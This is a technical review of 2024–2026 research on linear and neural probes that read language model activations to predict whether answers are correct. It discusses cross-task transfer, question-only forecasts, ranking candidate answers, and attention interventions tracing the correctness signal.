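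$$w = \alpha_1 w_1 + \alpha_2 w_2 + \dots + \alpha_6 w_6$$

Here they used labelled answers from the seventh task to choose the six coefficients $\alpha_i$, which gave the mixture an advantage that a normal transfer test doesn't allow. The mixture still performed worse than an unconstrained probe trained on that task. They conclude that the best direction for a new task lies outside the span of the other six directions.

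That conclusion seems right, but it doesn't mean that the tasks share nothing. If each probe combines a shared part with a task-specific part, a mixture of the other six can recover most of the shared part but not the part specific to the seventh task. The mixture would then do worse than the task's own probe but still rank answers better than chance.

More complicated probes didn't help. Azizian and colleagues tried a mixture of 16 small neural networks with a component that learned which network to use for each answer. Trained on six tasks, the mixture did about as well on the seventh as a linear probe trained on the same six. It did worse than a probe trained on the seventh task itself, even when they used that task to choose the mixture's settings.

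They also trained one linear probe on all seven tasks. It did almost as well on each task as a probe trained on that task alone, and so did a probe made by adding the seven separate probes' weight vectors. If the vectors are nearly at right angles, adding them causes little interference, so one probe can combine several unrelated signals. A jointly trained probe's success on its own training tasks is therefore weak evidence for a shared signal, and a task left out of training provides a more informative test.

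Azizian and colleagues and Liu and colleagues disagree less about transfer to new tasks than their conclusions suggest. Both found that probes are less accurate on a new task than probes trained on that task. Liu and colleagues emphasize that the remaining accuracy is well above chance, while Azizian and colleagues emphasize the loss. Liu and colleagues trained on 41 datasets of supplied answers, and Azizian and colleagues trained on six datasets of generated answers, so it is hard to tell whether the number of datasets or the source of the answers matters more. Six datasets are too few to show that broader training would also fail.

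Poor transfer matters to anyone using these probes on unfamiliar questions. Azizian and colleagues tried to keep the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers the probe accepts as correct, below 30% on a new task. They compared the ordinary cut-off with two versions of conformal prediction, which uses labelled examples to choose a cut-off that should limit the error rate.

| Method | Wrong answers accepted, average | Wrong answers accepted, 80th percentile | Correct answers accepted, average |
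|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cut-off | 34% | 69% | 52% |
| Standard conformal prediction | 25% | 47% | 56% |
| Conformal prediction for several tasks | 9% | 23% | 24% |

Standard conformal prediction met the target on average, but on some tasks it accepted nearly half the wrong answers. The version designed for several tasks was much safer but rejected about three quarters of the correct answers. A cautious cut-off can limit the harm from a probe that ranks answers badly, but it doesn't improve the ranking.

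### The tokens these probes read

Azizian and colleagues compared probes that read either the stop token, which marks the end of the response, or the token before it. They did not locate the exact answer, which may appear some distance before the end of a worked solution to a GSM8K problem.

The choice of token could affect the comparison of directions. On Math, for example, Orgad and colleagues found a much weaker signal at the last two tokens than at the exact answer. A probe trained where the signal is weaker will tend to have noisier weights, which lowers its cosine similarity with other probes even if the underlying signal is the same. Azizian and colleagues got similar results at the last layer and at one about three quarters of the way through the model, but the geometry at the exact answer tokens could still be different.

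The choice of token can't fully explain poor transfer. Orgad and colleagues used the best position for each test dataset, usually at or just after the exact answer, and most of their probes still transferred badly.

Azizian and colleagues cite Beigi and colleagues (2024), whose error detector used all of a model's layers and still did significantly worse on unfamiliar data. They also cite Zhang and colleagues (2025), who probed reasoning models and found that the probes transferred between similar datasets but failed when the type of reasoning changed.

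### Unfamiliar wording

Alternatively, the signal itself may weaken when a text is unlike the model's training data. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested this by altering statements while trying to preserve their meaning. They added typos and stray punctuation, reordered the words to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated the statements into French and Spanish. They also negated some statements, which reverses their truth value.

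They measured how unfamiliar a statement was by its perplexity, which is based on the probabilities that the model gives to its $N$ tokens:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(u_i \mid u_1, \dots, u_{i-1})\right)$$

Perplexity is higher when a model gives the tokens in a text lower probabilities. If it gives every token a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4. For the OLMo models, whose training data is public, Haller and colleagues confirmed that statements with high perplexity tended to contain word sequences rare in that data.

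The researchers trained more than 2,000 probes, both linear ones and small neural networks, on ten models and four datasets. They also used P(True), which relies on the model's own verdict. On Azaria and Mitchell's original statements, all three methods had an AUC of at least 0.96 with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The AUC fell as the altered statements became less familiar, and it fell more for P(True) than for the probes.

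How steeply the AUC declined as perplexity rose varied widely between datasets and models. The decline was steepest on MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects. Of the models, Llama 3.1 70B, the largest, had the steepest decline, while the AUC for Gemma-3 4B hardly fell. Restricting the MMLU test to questions that the model answered correctly raised the AUC, but it still fell about as fast with rising perplexity. So even when a model can answer a question in its usual form, a probe may still fail to detect whether an unusual version is true.

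Perplexity doesn't fully explain the drop in AUC. Translation reduced the AUC more than its effect on perplexity would suggest, and subjects whose original wording was unfamiliar were not always the most fragile. Some alterations may also have damaged the meaning. A typo in a city's name can make the city hard to identify, and a machine translation error can make the label wrong. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that natural paraphrases would make a better test, but say that sufficiently unusual ones are difficult to generate automatically.

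Haller and colleagues trained and tested each probe on text altered in the same way, so this experiment did not test transfer. A low AUC means that the probe found little signal in that text at all. They argue that earlier probes generalized badly because such representations are fragile. That could be true for unusual text, but it does not fit the main transfer failures described above. For example, a probe trained on Math detected errors on Math well, so the signal was there, but probes trained on other tasks did not detect it.

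### Three explanations of failed transfer

When the new task has a readable signal of its own, a failed transfer can have three explanations:

- The model has no signal that the two tasks share.
- The model has a shared signal, but the probe missed it or mixed it with something specific to the first task.
- The probe learned something other than truth, which happened to match the labels in its training data.

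Orgad et al. and Azizian et al. both favour the first explanation. It is the hardest to establish, because a failed probe only shows that one direction doesn't work on the new task, and the same activation space contains many others. The evidence for it gets stronger as researchers search more widely and still find no direction that transfers, so the leave-one-out and mixture experiments are more persuasive than tests of transfer between single pairs of datasets.

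A probe trained on one task can transfer poorly to another even when the two tasks share a signal. Suppose that correct and wrong answers differ by 2 units on average along a shared direction, on both task A and task B, and that scores within each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. This direction alone gives an AUC of 0.92 on either task. On task A, a second, independent feature separates the answers equally well, so a probe trained on A gives both features the same weight and reaches 0.98. On task B, the second feature is unrelated to correctness and varies with a standard deviation of 3, which lowers the same probe's AUC to 0.67.

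Even though a shared direction has an AUC of 0.92, a researcher who saw a drop from 0.98 to 0.67 might well conclude that the signal was specific to task A. Training on more tasks should help here, since a feature that works on only one of them becomes less useful to the probe. This fits the improvement Liu and colleagues saw as they added tasks.

The same improvement also fits the third explanation, because varied training data weakens misleading cues. The clearest example of a probe relying on such a cue comes from probes trained only on affirmative sentences, which did worse than chance on negated ones. Haller and colleagues found that a neural-network probe trained and tested on negated statements worked about as well as one for the original statements. The information was therefore available, and the earlier probes had learned the wrong feature. For a model's own answers, a misleading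 cue might be the topic of the question, the length of the answer or the label the model chose.

One way to tell these two explanations apart is to collect new training-task examples in which the suspected cue no longer matches correctness. A probe that learned only the cue should fail on these examples, while one that mixed a real shared signal with task-specific information should still do better than chance.

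It would also help to report whether a probe's AUC on a new task is above or below 0.5. A probe has no particular reason to be consistently wrong if two tasks share no signal, but it would be if it relied on a cue whose relation to correctness reverses between them. Orgad and colleagues' measure treats AUCs of 0.2 and 0.8 as the same, so their transfer scores can't show which failures were reversals.

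More than one explanation may apply to the same probe. A model could have both a general truth signal and skill-specific signals, and a probe trained on one dataset could pick up both, along with a misleading cue. In 2026, researchers tested for such combinations by training probes jointly across several domains.

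## What the answer tokens add to what is known before the answer, 2025 and 2026

A probe that reads the exact answer tokens could predict correctness well without using any information about the answer itself. The activation at "ford" can contain information about the whole question, and a model answers some kinds of question correctly far more often than others. If it is good at capital cities and bad at minor novelists, a probe can score well just by recognizing the kind of question. That information is available before the model writes anything, as P(IK) and Orgad and colleagues' own results at the end-of-question token had shown.

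In 2025 and 2026, researchers measured how accurately one can predict from the question alone whether a model will answer correctly. They also compared right and wrong answers to the same question, which such a prediction cannot tell apart.

### Forecasts from the question alone

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) probed six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters at the end-of-question token. The models answered by greedy decoding. For each model, the researchers computed the difference between its mean activations on questions it got right and questions it got wrong. They used this difference as a direction and scored each new question by how far its activation lay along that direction.

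They found the direction on TriviaQA and tested it on five other question sets. For comparison, they asked each model to state its confidence from 0 to 100%. They also trained an "assessor", a classifier that predicts a model's success without access to that model's activations. The assessor's only input is a vector that a separate OpenAI model computes from the question's text. The table gives the lowest and highest AUC among the six models.

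| Test set | What the questions ask | Direction from TriviaQA | Assessor | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | General trivia | 0.73 to 0.83 | 0.76 to 0.85 | 0.50 to 0.64 |
| Notable People | A person's year of birth | 0.68 to 0.83 | 0.58 to 0.72 | 0.50 to 0.64 |
| Cities | Which country a city is in | 0.73 to 0.88 | 0.66 to 0.71 | 0.50 to 0.76 |
| Medals | Who won an Olympic event | 0.59 to 0.77 | 0.57 to 0.64 | 0.50 to 0.67 |
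| Math operations | Sums such as 5 plus 2 | 0.78 to 0.86 | 0.34 to 0.53 | 0.50 to 0.91 |
| GSM8K | Math word problems | 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.56 to 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.60 |

On TriviaQA itself, the assessor beat the direction for five of the six models. An AUC of about 0.8 on trivia is therefore possible without reading the model's activations, because some questions are recognizably harder than others. A probe at the answer that reaches 0.85 on the same dataset has to be compared with this 0.8 rather than with the 0.5 expected by chance.

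The activations were more useful when the type of question changed. On the four new sets other than GSM8K, the direction beat both alternatives in 22 of 24 combinations of model and dataset. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the assessor had learned features of trivia wording that don't apply to other types of question, while the activations contain information about the model's own ability.

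The direction failed on GSM8K, and the researchers suggest that factual recall and mathematical reasoning may have separate correctness signals. But the same direction worked well on sums, perhaps because the difficulty of a sum can be judged from the size of the numbers, as in Kadavath and colleagues' arithmetic test. The models solved only 11% to 44% of the GSM8K problems, which suggests that they often answered without writing out their working.

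Some of the direction's success may come from predicting refusals. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer, and the questions that got this response lay at the low end of the direction. Orgad and colleagues had excluded refusals. For Mistral 7B, questions about the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein lay at the high end. The question about A. A. Milne also scored high, although the model answered 1892 and he was born in 1882. A signal for how well known a person is would produce this pattern, but it can't show that a particular year is wrong.

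### Mathematics and code

A direction found on trivia may fail on mathematics even if the end-of-question token has a usable signal for mathematics. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes directly on mathematics and programming. The probes read one of the last few tokens of the prompt, which include the formatting markers that follow the question in a chat model.

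The AUC for mathematics, averaged over GSM8K and two sets of competition problems, ranged from 0.64 to 0.85, depending on the model and how it produced its answers. On programming problems, where success meant that at least one of five attempts worked, the AUC ranged from 0.67 to 0.91. So correctness is partly predictable in advance on these tasks too, and the poor result on GSM8K was at least partly a failure of transfer.

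Simpler predictors explain some of this. On programming, a classifier that used only the words in the question had an AUC of up to 0.86. On mathematics, this classifier did worse than the probe in every setting, but for one small model, question length alone had an AUC of 0.73, against the probe's 0.68.

Lugoloobi and colleagues also separated difficulty for people from difficulty for a particular model. They used about 4,000 competition problems with difficulty ratings based on students' results. Probes predicted these human ratings with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, but predicted the model's own success rate with correlations of only 0.40 to 0.64. Even so, a probe trained on the model's own results predicted the model's failures better than the human ratings did. The pre-answer signal therefore includes information specific to the model as well as the general difficulty of the problem.

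The forecasts got worse when the model reasoned more before answering. The table shows results for GPT-OSS-20B on mathematics at three reasoning settings. The model's answer is the most common of five answers it gave.

| Reasoning setting | Accuracy | Linear probe (AUC) | Neural-network probe (AUC) | Words in the question (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
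| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

One plausible reason is that a long chain of reasoning gives the model many chances to make or correct a mistake after the question ends. Lugoloobi and colleagues instead take the neural-network probe's 0.76 as a sign that the signal is still present but no longer linear. The evidence for that is thin, because the neural network did worse than the linear probe at the medium setting. When the probes predicted the success rate on the competition problems instead, the neural network's score also fell further than the linear probe's as reasoning increased.

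### Reading the answer as well

If the question already contains this much information, a fair test of the answer tokens should compare them with the best available forecast from the question alone. The detector in *DRIFT* forecasts better than a probe at one token because it is a small neural network that reads the activations at every token of the question. The researchers trained one version on the question alone and another on the question and answer together.

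| Model | TriviaQA (AUC) | NQ-Open (AUC) | MMLU-Pro (AUC) | WebQuestions (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B Chat, question | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| LLaMA-2 7B Chat, with answer | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, question | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with answer | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Gemma-3-4B, question | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
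| Gemma-3-4B, with answer | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.83 |

Adding the answer raised the AUC in all 12 cases, by 0.012 to 0.069 and by 0.044 on average. Orgad and colleagues found a larger average gain of about 0.11 when they moved a linear probe from the end of the question to the exact answer. The comparison is rough because the models and most of the datasets differ, but it suggests that some of the gain at the exact answer comes from information about the question that was already present before the answer and was missed by a linear probe at the question's last token.

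Even the smaller gain might not come from information about the answer's correctness. The researchers collected only one answer per question, so any right and wrong answers they compared also came from different questions. Separating the effect of correctness from the effect of the question requires more answers per question.

### Why difficulty cannot rank answers to one question

Suppose a model answers an easy question ten times and gets nine right, and answers a hard question ten times and gets one right. A probe that detects only difficulty would give every answer to the same question the same score.

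| Question | Right answers | Wrong answers | Score for every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Hard | 1 | 9 | 0.1 |

Ten right and ten wrong answers make 100 pairs. In 81 of them, a right answer to the easy question is paired with a wrong answer to the hard one, and the probe ranks the pair correctly. In one pair, the right answer is to the hard question and the wrong answer is to the easy one, and the probe ranks it incorrectly. The other 18 pairs are ties, which each count as half. The AUC is $(81 + 9)/100 = 0.90$.

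All 18 ties are between answers to the same question, so although the probe looks like an excellent error detector, using it to choose the best answer to each question would be no better than choosing at random. The chosen answer would be right 90% of the time on the easy question and 10% on the hard one. Any probe that does better must be using something that differs between the answers.

### Choosing among thirty answers

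Orgad and colleagues ran this test in their 2024 study. They sampled 30 responses to each question, scored each one with the probe at the last exact answer token, and chose the highest-scoring one. They compared the accuracy of this method with that of greedy decoding, a random choice among the 30, and a majority vote for the most common answer. The results below are for Mistral-7b-instruct.

| Questions | Greedy | Random | Majority | Probe |
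|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, all | 63% | 64% | 67% | 71% |
| TriviaQA, mostly right with some errors | 88% | 83% | 99% | 89% |
| TriviaQA, mostly one wrong answer, right answer at least once | 11% | 15% | 0% | 53% |
| TriviaQA, right and wrong about equally common | 32% | 45% | 50% | 78% |
| TriviaQA, more than ten answers, right answer at least once | 23% | 19% | 38% | 56% |
| Math, all | 55% | 52% | 57% | 70% |
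| Winobias, all | 77% | 77% | 77% | 79% |

The probe beat random choice in all 12 combinations of the four models and three tasks, by 2 to 25 percentage points. A signal that reflected only the question could not do this, so the probe must be using information about the answers themselves.

The third row covers questions where the model's most likely answer is wrong, so the probe can't have beaten random choice there by simply selecting that answer. It found the right answer 53% of the time, compared with 15% for a random choice. For the question about the World Heritage town in Wales, for example, it picked the single "Blaenavon" over all the "Caerleon" answers.

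These gains of 40 points or more over greedy decoding overstate the method's practical value. Orgad and colleagues sorted the questions using the correct answers, which would not be available in practice. This sorting guarantees that majority voting fails where one wrong answer dominates and nearly always succeeds where most answers are right. In the latter group, the probe did ten points worse than majority voting. Across all the trivia questions, the probe beat majority voting by four points for this model. For the base version of Mistral-7b, it did three points worse, at 62% against 65%.

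The possible leak from how Orgad and colleagues located right and wrong answers to open-ended questions could have helped the probe here too.

### Ranking every plausible answer

In *Inside-Out* (2025), Gekhman, Ben David, Orgad and colleagues designed a more controlled test of whether models hold more factual knowledge than their outputs show. A probe that recognizes a wrong answer is weak evidence of such knowledge, because it may detect only that the model is uncertain, and a model can be uncertain about "Caerleon" without having any information about Blaenavon. The researchers argue that ranking the right answer above every plausible wrong one is much better evidence.

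For a question $q$, they take all pairs of one correct answer $a$ and one incorrect answer $\tilde{a}$. If $S$ is a method of scoring answers and $N$ is the number of pairs, its knowledge score is the share of pairs it ranks correctly:

$$K_q = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{(a, \tilde{a})} \mathbb{1}\left[S(q, a) > S(q, \tilde{a})\right]$$

The bracket is 1 if the correct answer scores higher and 0 otherwise. This is much like an AUC, but it is calculated separately for each question and gives no credit for ties. A probe that detects only difficulty gives both answers in every pair the same score, so its $K$ is 0.

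The researchers tested the instruct versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, product makers, record labels and authors. Each model gave one greedy answer and 1,000 sampled answers to each question, and another language model judged which were correct. The researchers added the accepted answer if it was missing from the model's answers.

Gekhman and colleagues trained a linear probe on the model's activations as it processed a question and a candidate answer. For the training data, they mostly used questions that the model answered correctly by greedy decoding, and paired each correct answer with a wrong one sampled for the same question. They compared the probe with the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and P(True).

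*Inside-Out* gives an example in which Gemma is asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
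| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Two correct and four incorrect answers give eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The generation probability ranks three pairs correctly, for a $K$ of 0.375. P(True) ranks five correctly, and the probe ranks all eight. Yet all the probe's scores are below 0.5, so an error detector with that cut-off would flag every answer, including the two correct ones. A method can therefore rank the answers to one question well but judge a single answer poorly, just as the difficulty probe above was good at the pooled comparison but useless within a question.

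The probe had the highest average $K$ in all 12 combinations of model and type of fact. On average, its $K$ was 40% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best score based on the model's output. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, where P(True) worked well.

The size of this gap depends on the methods tested, because a better output-based score would shrink it and a better probe would widen it. Gekhman and colleagues define hidden knowledge as present when an internal score outperforms every possible score based on the output, but they could test only a few output-based scores. They also trained the probe on labelled answers but gave P(True) no such training.

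### Answers the model never gives

On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the accepted answer above every wrong one even though none of the 1,001 generated answers was correct. "Volvo Buses" is a milder example, since the model never generated that name but did sometimes answer "Volvo".

These cases also help to rule out the possibility that a probe only learned to prefer probable answers. It could have learned this because the training data paired greedy right answers with wrong ones sampled at a high temperature, a setting that makes improbable words more likely. An answer that never appears in 1,000 samples is very improbable, so a preference for probable answers would lower its rank.

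Other shortcuts remain possible. For instance, right answers might be better-known names or fit the question type more closely. Ranking the same answers with a different language model's activations would show how much of the result depends on what this particular model learned.

Google Research's *Empty shelves or lost keys?* reports, from models' behaviour alone, that many factual errors by frontier models such as Gemini 3 and GPT-5 are better explained by a failure to recall a fact than by the fact's absence from the model. This supports the idea that models store facts they don't produce, but it doesn't show that a linear probe is reading those facts.

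The practical gain in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment was small. Choosing the sample the probe scored highest among the 1,000 raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, while majority voting reached 22.0%. A perfect selector would have reached 44.3%. If the accepted answer had been added to the samples whenever it was missing, the probe would have reached 32.0%.

Choosing the best answer is much harder than ranking most pairs correctly. If a question has one right answer and 100 wrong ones, a probe that ranks the right answer above 99 of the wrong ones has a $K$ of 0.99 but still chooses a wrong answer.

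### Following the signal through a longer response

Short answers don't show how the signal builds up over a response that contains reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, DRIFT's AUC for Qwen2.5-7B rose by 4.9 points between the first 5% of the response and the full response. The separately trained question-only detector was also about 4.9 points below the full detector. The first 5% of the response therefore seems to add little beyond the question, and the forecast seems to improve gradually after that.

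Two features of the test complicate this reading. The researchers trained the detector on whole responses and then cut them short for testing, so some of the early weakness may come from unfamiliar input. Cutting by percentage also reveals the length of the full response. For example, 5% of a 1,000-token response is 50 tokens, but 5% of a 200-token response is ten. If the model writes more on hard problems, the detector could use the number of tokens to predict errors. Cutting after a fixed number of tokens would avoid this and be closer to real use, since nobody knows the final length while the model is still writing.

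More text doesn't always help a probe that reads a single token. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, found that probes worked better at the end of the first sentence than at the last generated token. They attribute this to the later text, which may repeat itself, contradict the answer or change the subject. Cutting responses after the first sentence also improved the other detectors they tested.

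Their explanation suggests another possible reason for the lower AUCs that Orgad and colleagues found late in the response. Unrelated material may make the correctness signal harder to read, even if the signal does not fade once the model has finished with the answer.

Wang and colleagues propose using the end of the first sentence instead of the exact answer, which they say is impractical to locate without the accepted answer or another language model. This overstates the difficulty, since Orgad and colleagues' models could usually extract their own answers, though doing so takes extra computation. The substitute makes sense for a reply like "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford", where the full stop closely follows the answer, but less so for a worked solution, whose first sentence may only restate the problem.

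Reasoning models offer another way to compare answers to one question. A model might propose 12, check its work and settle on 15. Zhang and colleagues, whose 2025 probes are covered in the discussion of transfer, studied such intermediate answers, each of which can be labeled correct or incorrect. But a later answer also follows more text, and it may be more likely to be right because the model has checked its work. A probe could then score well by detecting how far along the response is.

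### Controlling for position

Holding the question fixed rules out question difficulty as an explanation, but not position. In the studies of looped language models and image captions described earlier, detectors using position alone performed at least as well as those using the model's internals.

A study of text responses could control for this by sampling many responses to each question and recording where the exact answer starts, how many tokens it has and how long the response is. A classifier trained only on these numbers would be the baseline. To show that the probe adds information, including its score would have to improve the classifier's ranking of new answers to the same question. The study could also compare right and wrong answers that start at the same token position and have the same length, since position and length can't distinguish them.

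Gekhman and colleagues' design removes much of the problem because each candidate is a short answer placed directly after the question, so the answers start at the same position and differ mainly in length. For free-form responses, researchers could get close to this by giving the model the start of a sentence, such as "The capital of Connecticut is", and sampling only the answer.

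## How correctness information reaches the answer tokens and the token after them, 2026

A probe at "ford" can use information about the question only if attention has carried it there. Researchers can block that transfer by setting the attention from one token to another to zero while the model runs. In 2026, two groups used this and other interventions to trace the source of the signal near the answer. One group studied probes for correctness, and the other studied stated confidence, which is what a model says when asked how likely its answer is to be correct.

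### Blocking attention to the question

In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues probed 12 models, from Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3-70B, including two reasoning models. They used TriviaQA, HotpotQA, Natural Questions and PopQA, which has many factual questions about obscure subjects.

They defined exact question tokens by analogy with exact answer tokens. The exact question tokens in "What is the capital of South Carolina?" are "capital" and "South Carolina". GPT-4o located the exact tokens in each question and answer, and was over 95% accurate in a manual check.

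For a probe that reads layer $k$, Luo and colleagues blocked all later tokens from attending to the exact question tokens in layers 1 to $k$. The answer tokens stayed the same, but their activations could no longer draw on "South Carolina". They called a case question-anchored if the probe's prediction changed between "correct" and "wrong", and answer-anchored if it stayed the same.

The probe's score changed a lot in the question-anchored cases but hardly changed in the answer-anchored ones. Blocking randomly chosen question tokens made much less difference in both groups. The researchers concluded that correctness information reaches the probe by two routes, one from the question to the answer and one starting in the answer itself.

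Some of this contrast follows from how they sorted the cases. Suppose blocking lowered every score by an amount between 0 and 0.6, with all amounts equally common. There would be only one kind of case, but the answers whose verdict changed would still have a larger average drop than the rest. But the sorting doesn't guarantee that the other group's scores stay almost the same, since a score can fall from 0.95 to 0.55 without crossing the cut-off. Their small change is therefore some evidence that many verdicts don't depend on the exact question tokens.

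A preliminary analysis avoided the sorting. The researchers multiplied each attention weight $A$ by the gradient of the probe's loss with respect to it, to estimate how much the link from question to answer mattered. On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, the results had two peaks, one near zero and one much higher. But this measure also depends on how well the probe did. If $p$ is the probe's score, $z$ is the sum before the sigmoid and $y$ is the label (1 or 0), then

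$$\left|A\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A}\right| = |p - y|\,\left|A\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial A}\right|$$

When the probe is confident and correct, $|p-y|$ is close to zero, so the whole measure is close to zero no matter how much the score depends on the question. The peak near zero may therefore include many easy cases as well as cases where the score doesn't depend on the question.

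### Replacing the question and removing it

Two further tests provide stronger evidence because the researchers did not use their results to sort the cases. In the replacement test, they took questions the model had answered correctly and swapped the exact question tokens for those of another question. For example, replacing "South Carolina" with "Connecticut" makes the answer "Columbia" wrong. If a probe reflects the fit between question and answer, its prediction should change. The prediction changed much more often in question-anchored cases than in answer-anchored ones, and swapping random tokens instead had less effect.

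In the other test, they deleted the question and ran the model on the answer alone. The probe's scores changed substantially for question-anchored cases and very little for answer-anchored ones.

These results could still partly reflect how close each score was to the cut-off. A borderline case changes verdict easily, so blocking would tend to place it in the question-anchored group, and replacement would tend to change its verdict again. Measuring the change in score doesn't fully solve this, because the sigmoid is steepest in the middle. If $z$ falls by 1, the score can drop from 0.62 to 0.38 in a borderline case but only from 0.98 to 0.95 in a confident one. Comparing cases with the same original score would show how much of the difference remains.

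### What the answer could reveal without its question

Some answers repeat the question. "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford" is a complete statement, so a probe can classify it as true or false without the question, as Azaria and Mitchell's classifier did with supplied sentences. The repetition is less obvious in an example from *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, where the model replies "It is Columbia" and goes on to mention the South Carolina State House. A probe at the end of that response can use the state's name even after the researchers remove the question.

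At the last exact answer token, the same response contains only "It is Columbia". The probe might then use how familiar the name is, or how often it is a correct answer. Suppose a model tends to guess "London" when it doesn't know an obscure painter's birthplace. A probe could learn that "London" is often wrong in such a dataset. This would help the probe detect errors, but it would also give "London" a low score when the painter was born there. Testing the probe on the same answer to several questions, only some of which it answers correctly, would reveal this shortcut.

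An unchanged verdict doesn't always mean that the evidence comes from the answer. Luo and colleagues found a similar split when they probed the token just before the exact answer, where the activation cannot contain the answer, and the blocking still left some verdicts unchanged. The probe may have relied on other words in the question, or it may return a default verdict when it has little information.

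### Accuracy, popularity and the default verdict

Question-anchored answers were more accurate than answer-anchored ones. On PopQA, they also tended to be about more popular subjects. The researchers suggest that the correctness signal depends on the question when the model knows the relevant facts, and on patterns in the model's answer when it doesn't.

A default verdict could produce the same association. If blocking mostly pushes scores towards "wrong", only answers that the probe first called correct can change verdict, and those answers are more accurate than average. For example, suppose the probe calls 50 answers correct, of which 40 are correct, and 50 wrong, of which 10 are correct. If blocking reverses the verdict on a random 30 of the first 50, about 24 of those 30 (80%) will be correct, compared with about 26 of the other 70 (37%). This gap arises even though the example has no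 separate routes.

Popular subjects could then be more common in the question-anchored group simply because models answer questions about them more accurately. To test this, one could compare the groups only among answers that the probe originally classified as correct.

Luo and colleagues also trained probes on the unblocked activations to predict each case's group. The AUC ranged from 0.75 to 0.93 across three models and four datasets. They call this self-awareness, but the result shows only that a classifier can predict the group. If the group depends on the probe's original verdict, some of this performance may come from predicting the verdict.

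### Using the two routes to detect errors

The researchers built two detectors from these results. One uses a separate probe for each group and weights the two probes' scores by the predicted group. The other changes how strongly the exact answer tokens attend to the question, by an amount that depends on the predicted group, and then applies a probe. It changes attention only during detection, so the model's answers stay the same. The table gives AUCs for Llama-3-8B.

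| Detector | PopQA | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum logit | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Ordinary linear probe | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Two ordinary probes combined | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| One probe for each group | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Adjusted attention | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

Across the six models with full results, using a separate probe for each group raised the AUC over an ordinary probe by 0.01 to 0.06. Adjusting the attention raised it by 0.02 to 0.12, or 0.05 on average. The researchers put the gain at up to 10% in their introduction.

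Sorting the cases is therefore useful, but these gains are not strong evidence for two mechanisms. Weighting two linear probes by a third classifier produces a more flexible detector, and the attention method learns two extra numbers for each attention head. A fair comparison would use an equally flexible detector without information about the groups.

### Stated confidence and the line break after the answer

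In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) report causal evidence about the token after the answer. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, a 62-layer model, on TriviaQA. They showed the model a question and its earlier answer, followed by a line break and an instruction to rate the answer. The ten possible ratings ran from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ended with a colon, after which the model gave its rating.

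The model might compute its confidence at that final colon, when it has to produce a rating, or it might assess the answer as soon as the answer ends and retrieve that assessment later. Causal attention lets us distinguish these possibilities, because the activation at the line break cannot depend on the instruction that follows.

The researchers tested this with several interventions:

- In steering, they took the difference in mean activation between 25 answers with the highest stated confidence and 25 with the lowest. They then added this vector to, or subtracted it from, the activations for other answers. All 50 answers were correct, so the vector did not simply separate right answers from wrong ones.
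- In patching, they replaced the embeddings of the answer tokens with averages, which reduced stated confidence to the lowest class. They then restored the original activation at one token and layer.
- In ablation, they replaced the activation at one token with an average over high- and low-confidence cases.
- In swapping, they copied an activation from one case into another with a different level of confidence. Swaps between cases with similar confidence served as a control for the general disruption.

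| Intervention | Line break after the answer | Final colon | Token after the line break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Shifts confidence, most at layers 21 to 25 | Shifts confidence, most at layers 30 to 35 | No effect |
| Patching | Partial recovery, peaking at layer 25 | Near-complete recovery in late layers | No recovery |
| Ablation | Partial disruption, peaking at layer 25 | Partial disruption after layer 30 | No effect |
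| Swapping | Shifts confidence towards the donor's level, peaking at layer 26 | Same effect, in later layers | No effect |

The effects appear at the line break several layers before they appear at the colon, as expected if the model stores an assessment and uses it later. In the swaps, the question and answer stay the same but the rating moves towards that of another case, so the line break is unlikely to hold only a copy of the answer.

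Patching at the line break restored only about 24% of the lost confidence at layer 25. Kumaran and colleagues attribute this to the damaged answer tokens, which continued to affect every other position. They also allow that stored confidence is only one of several overlapping mechanisms.

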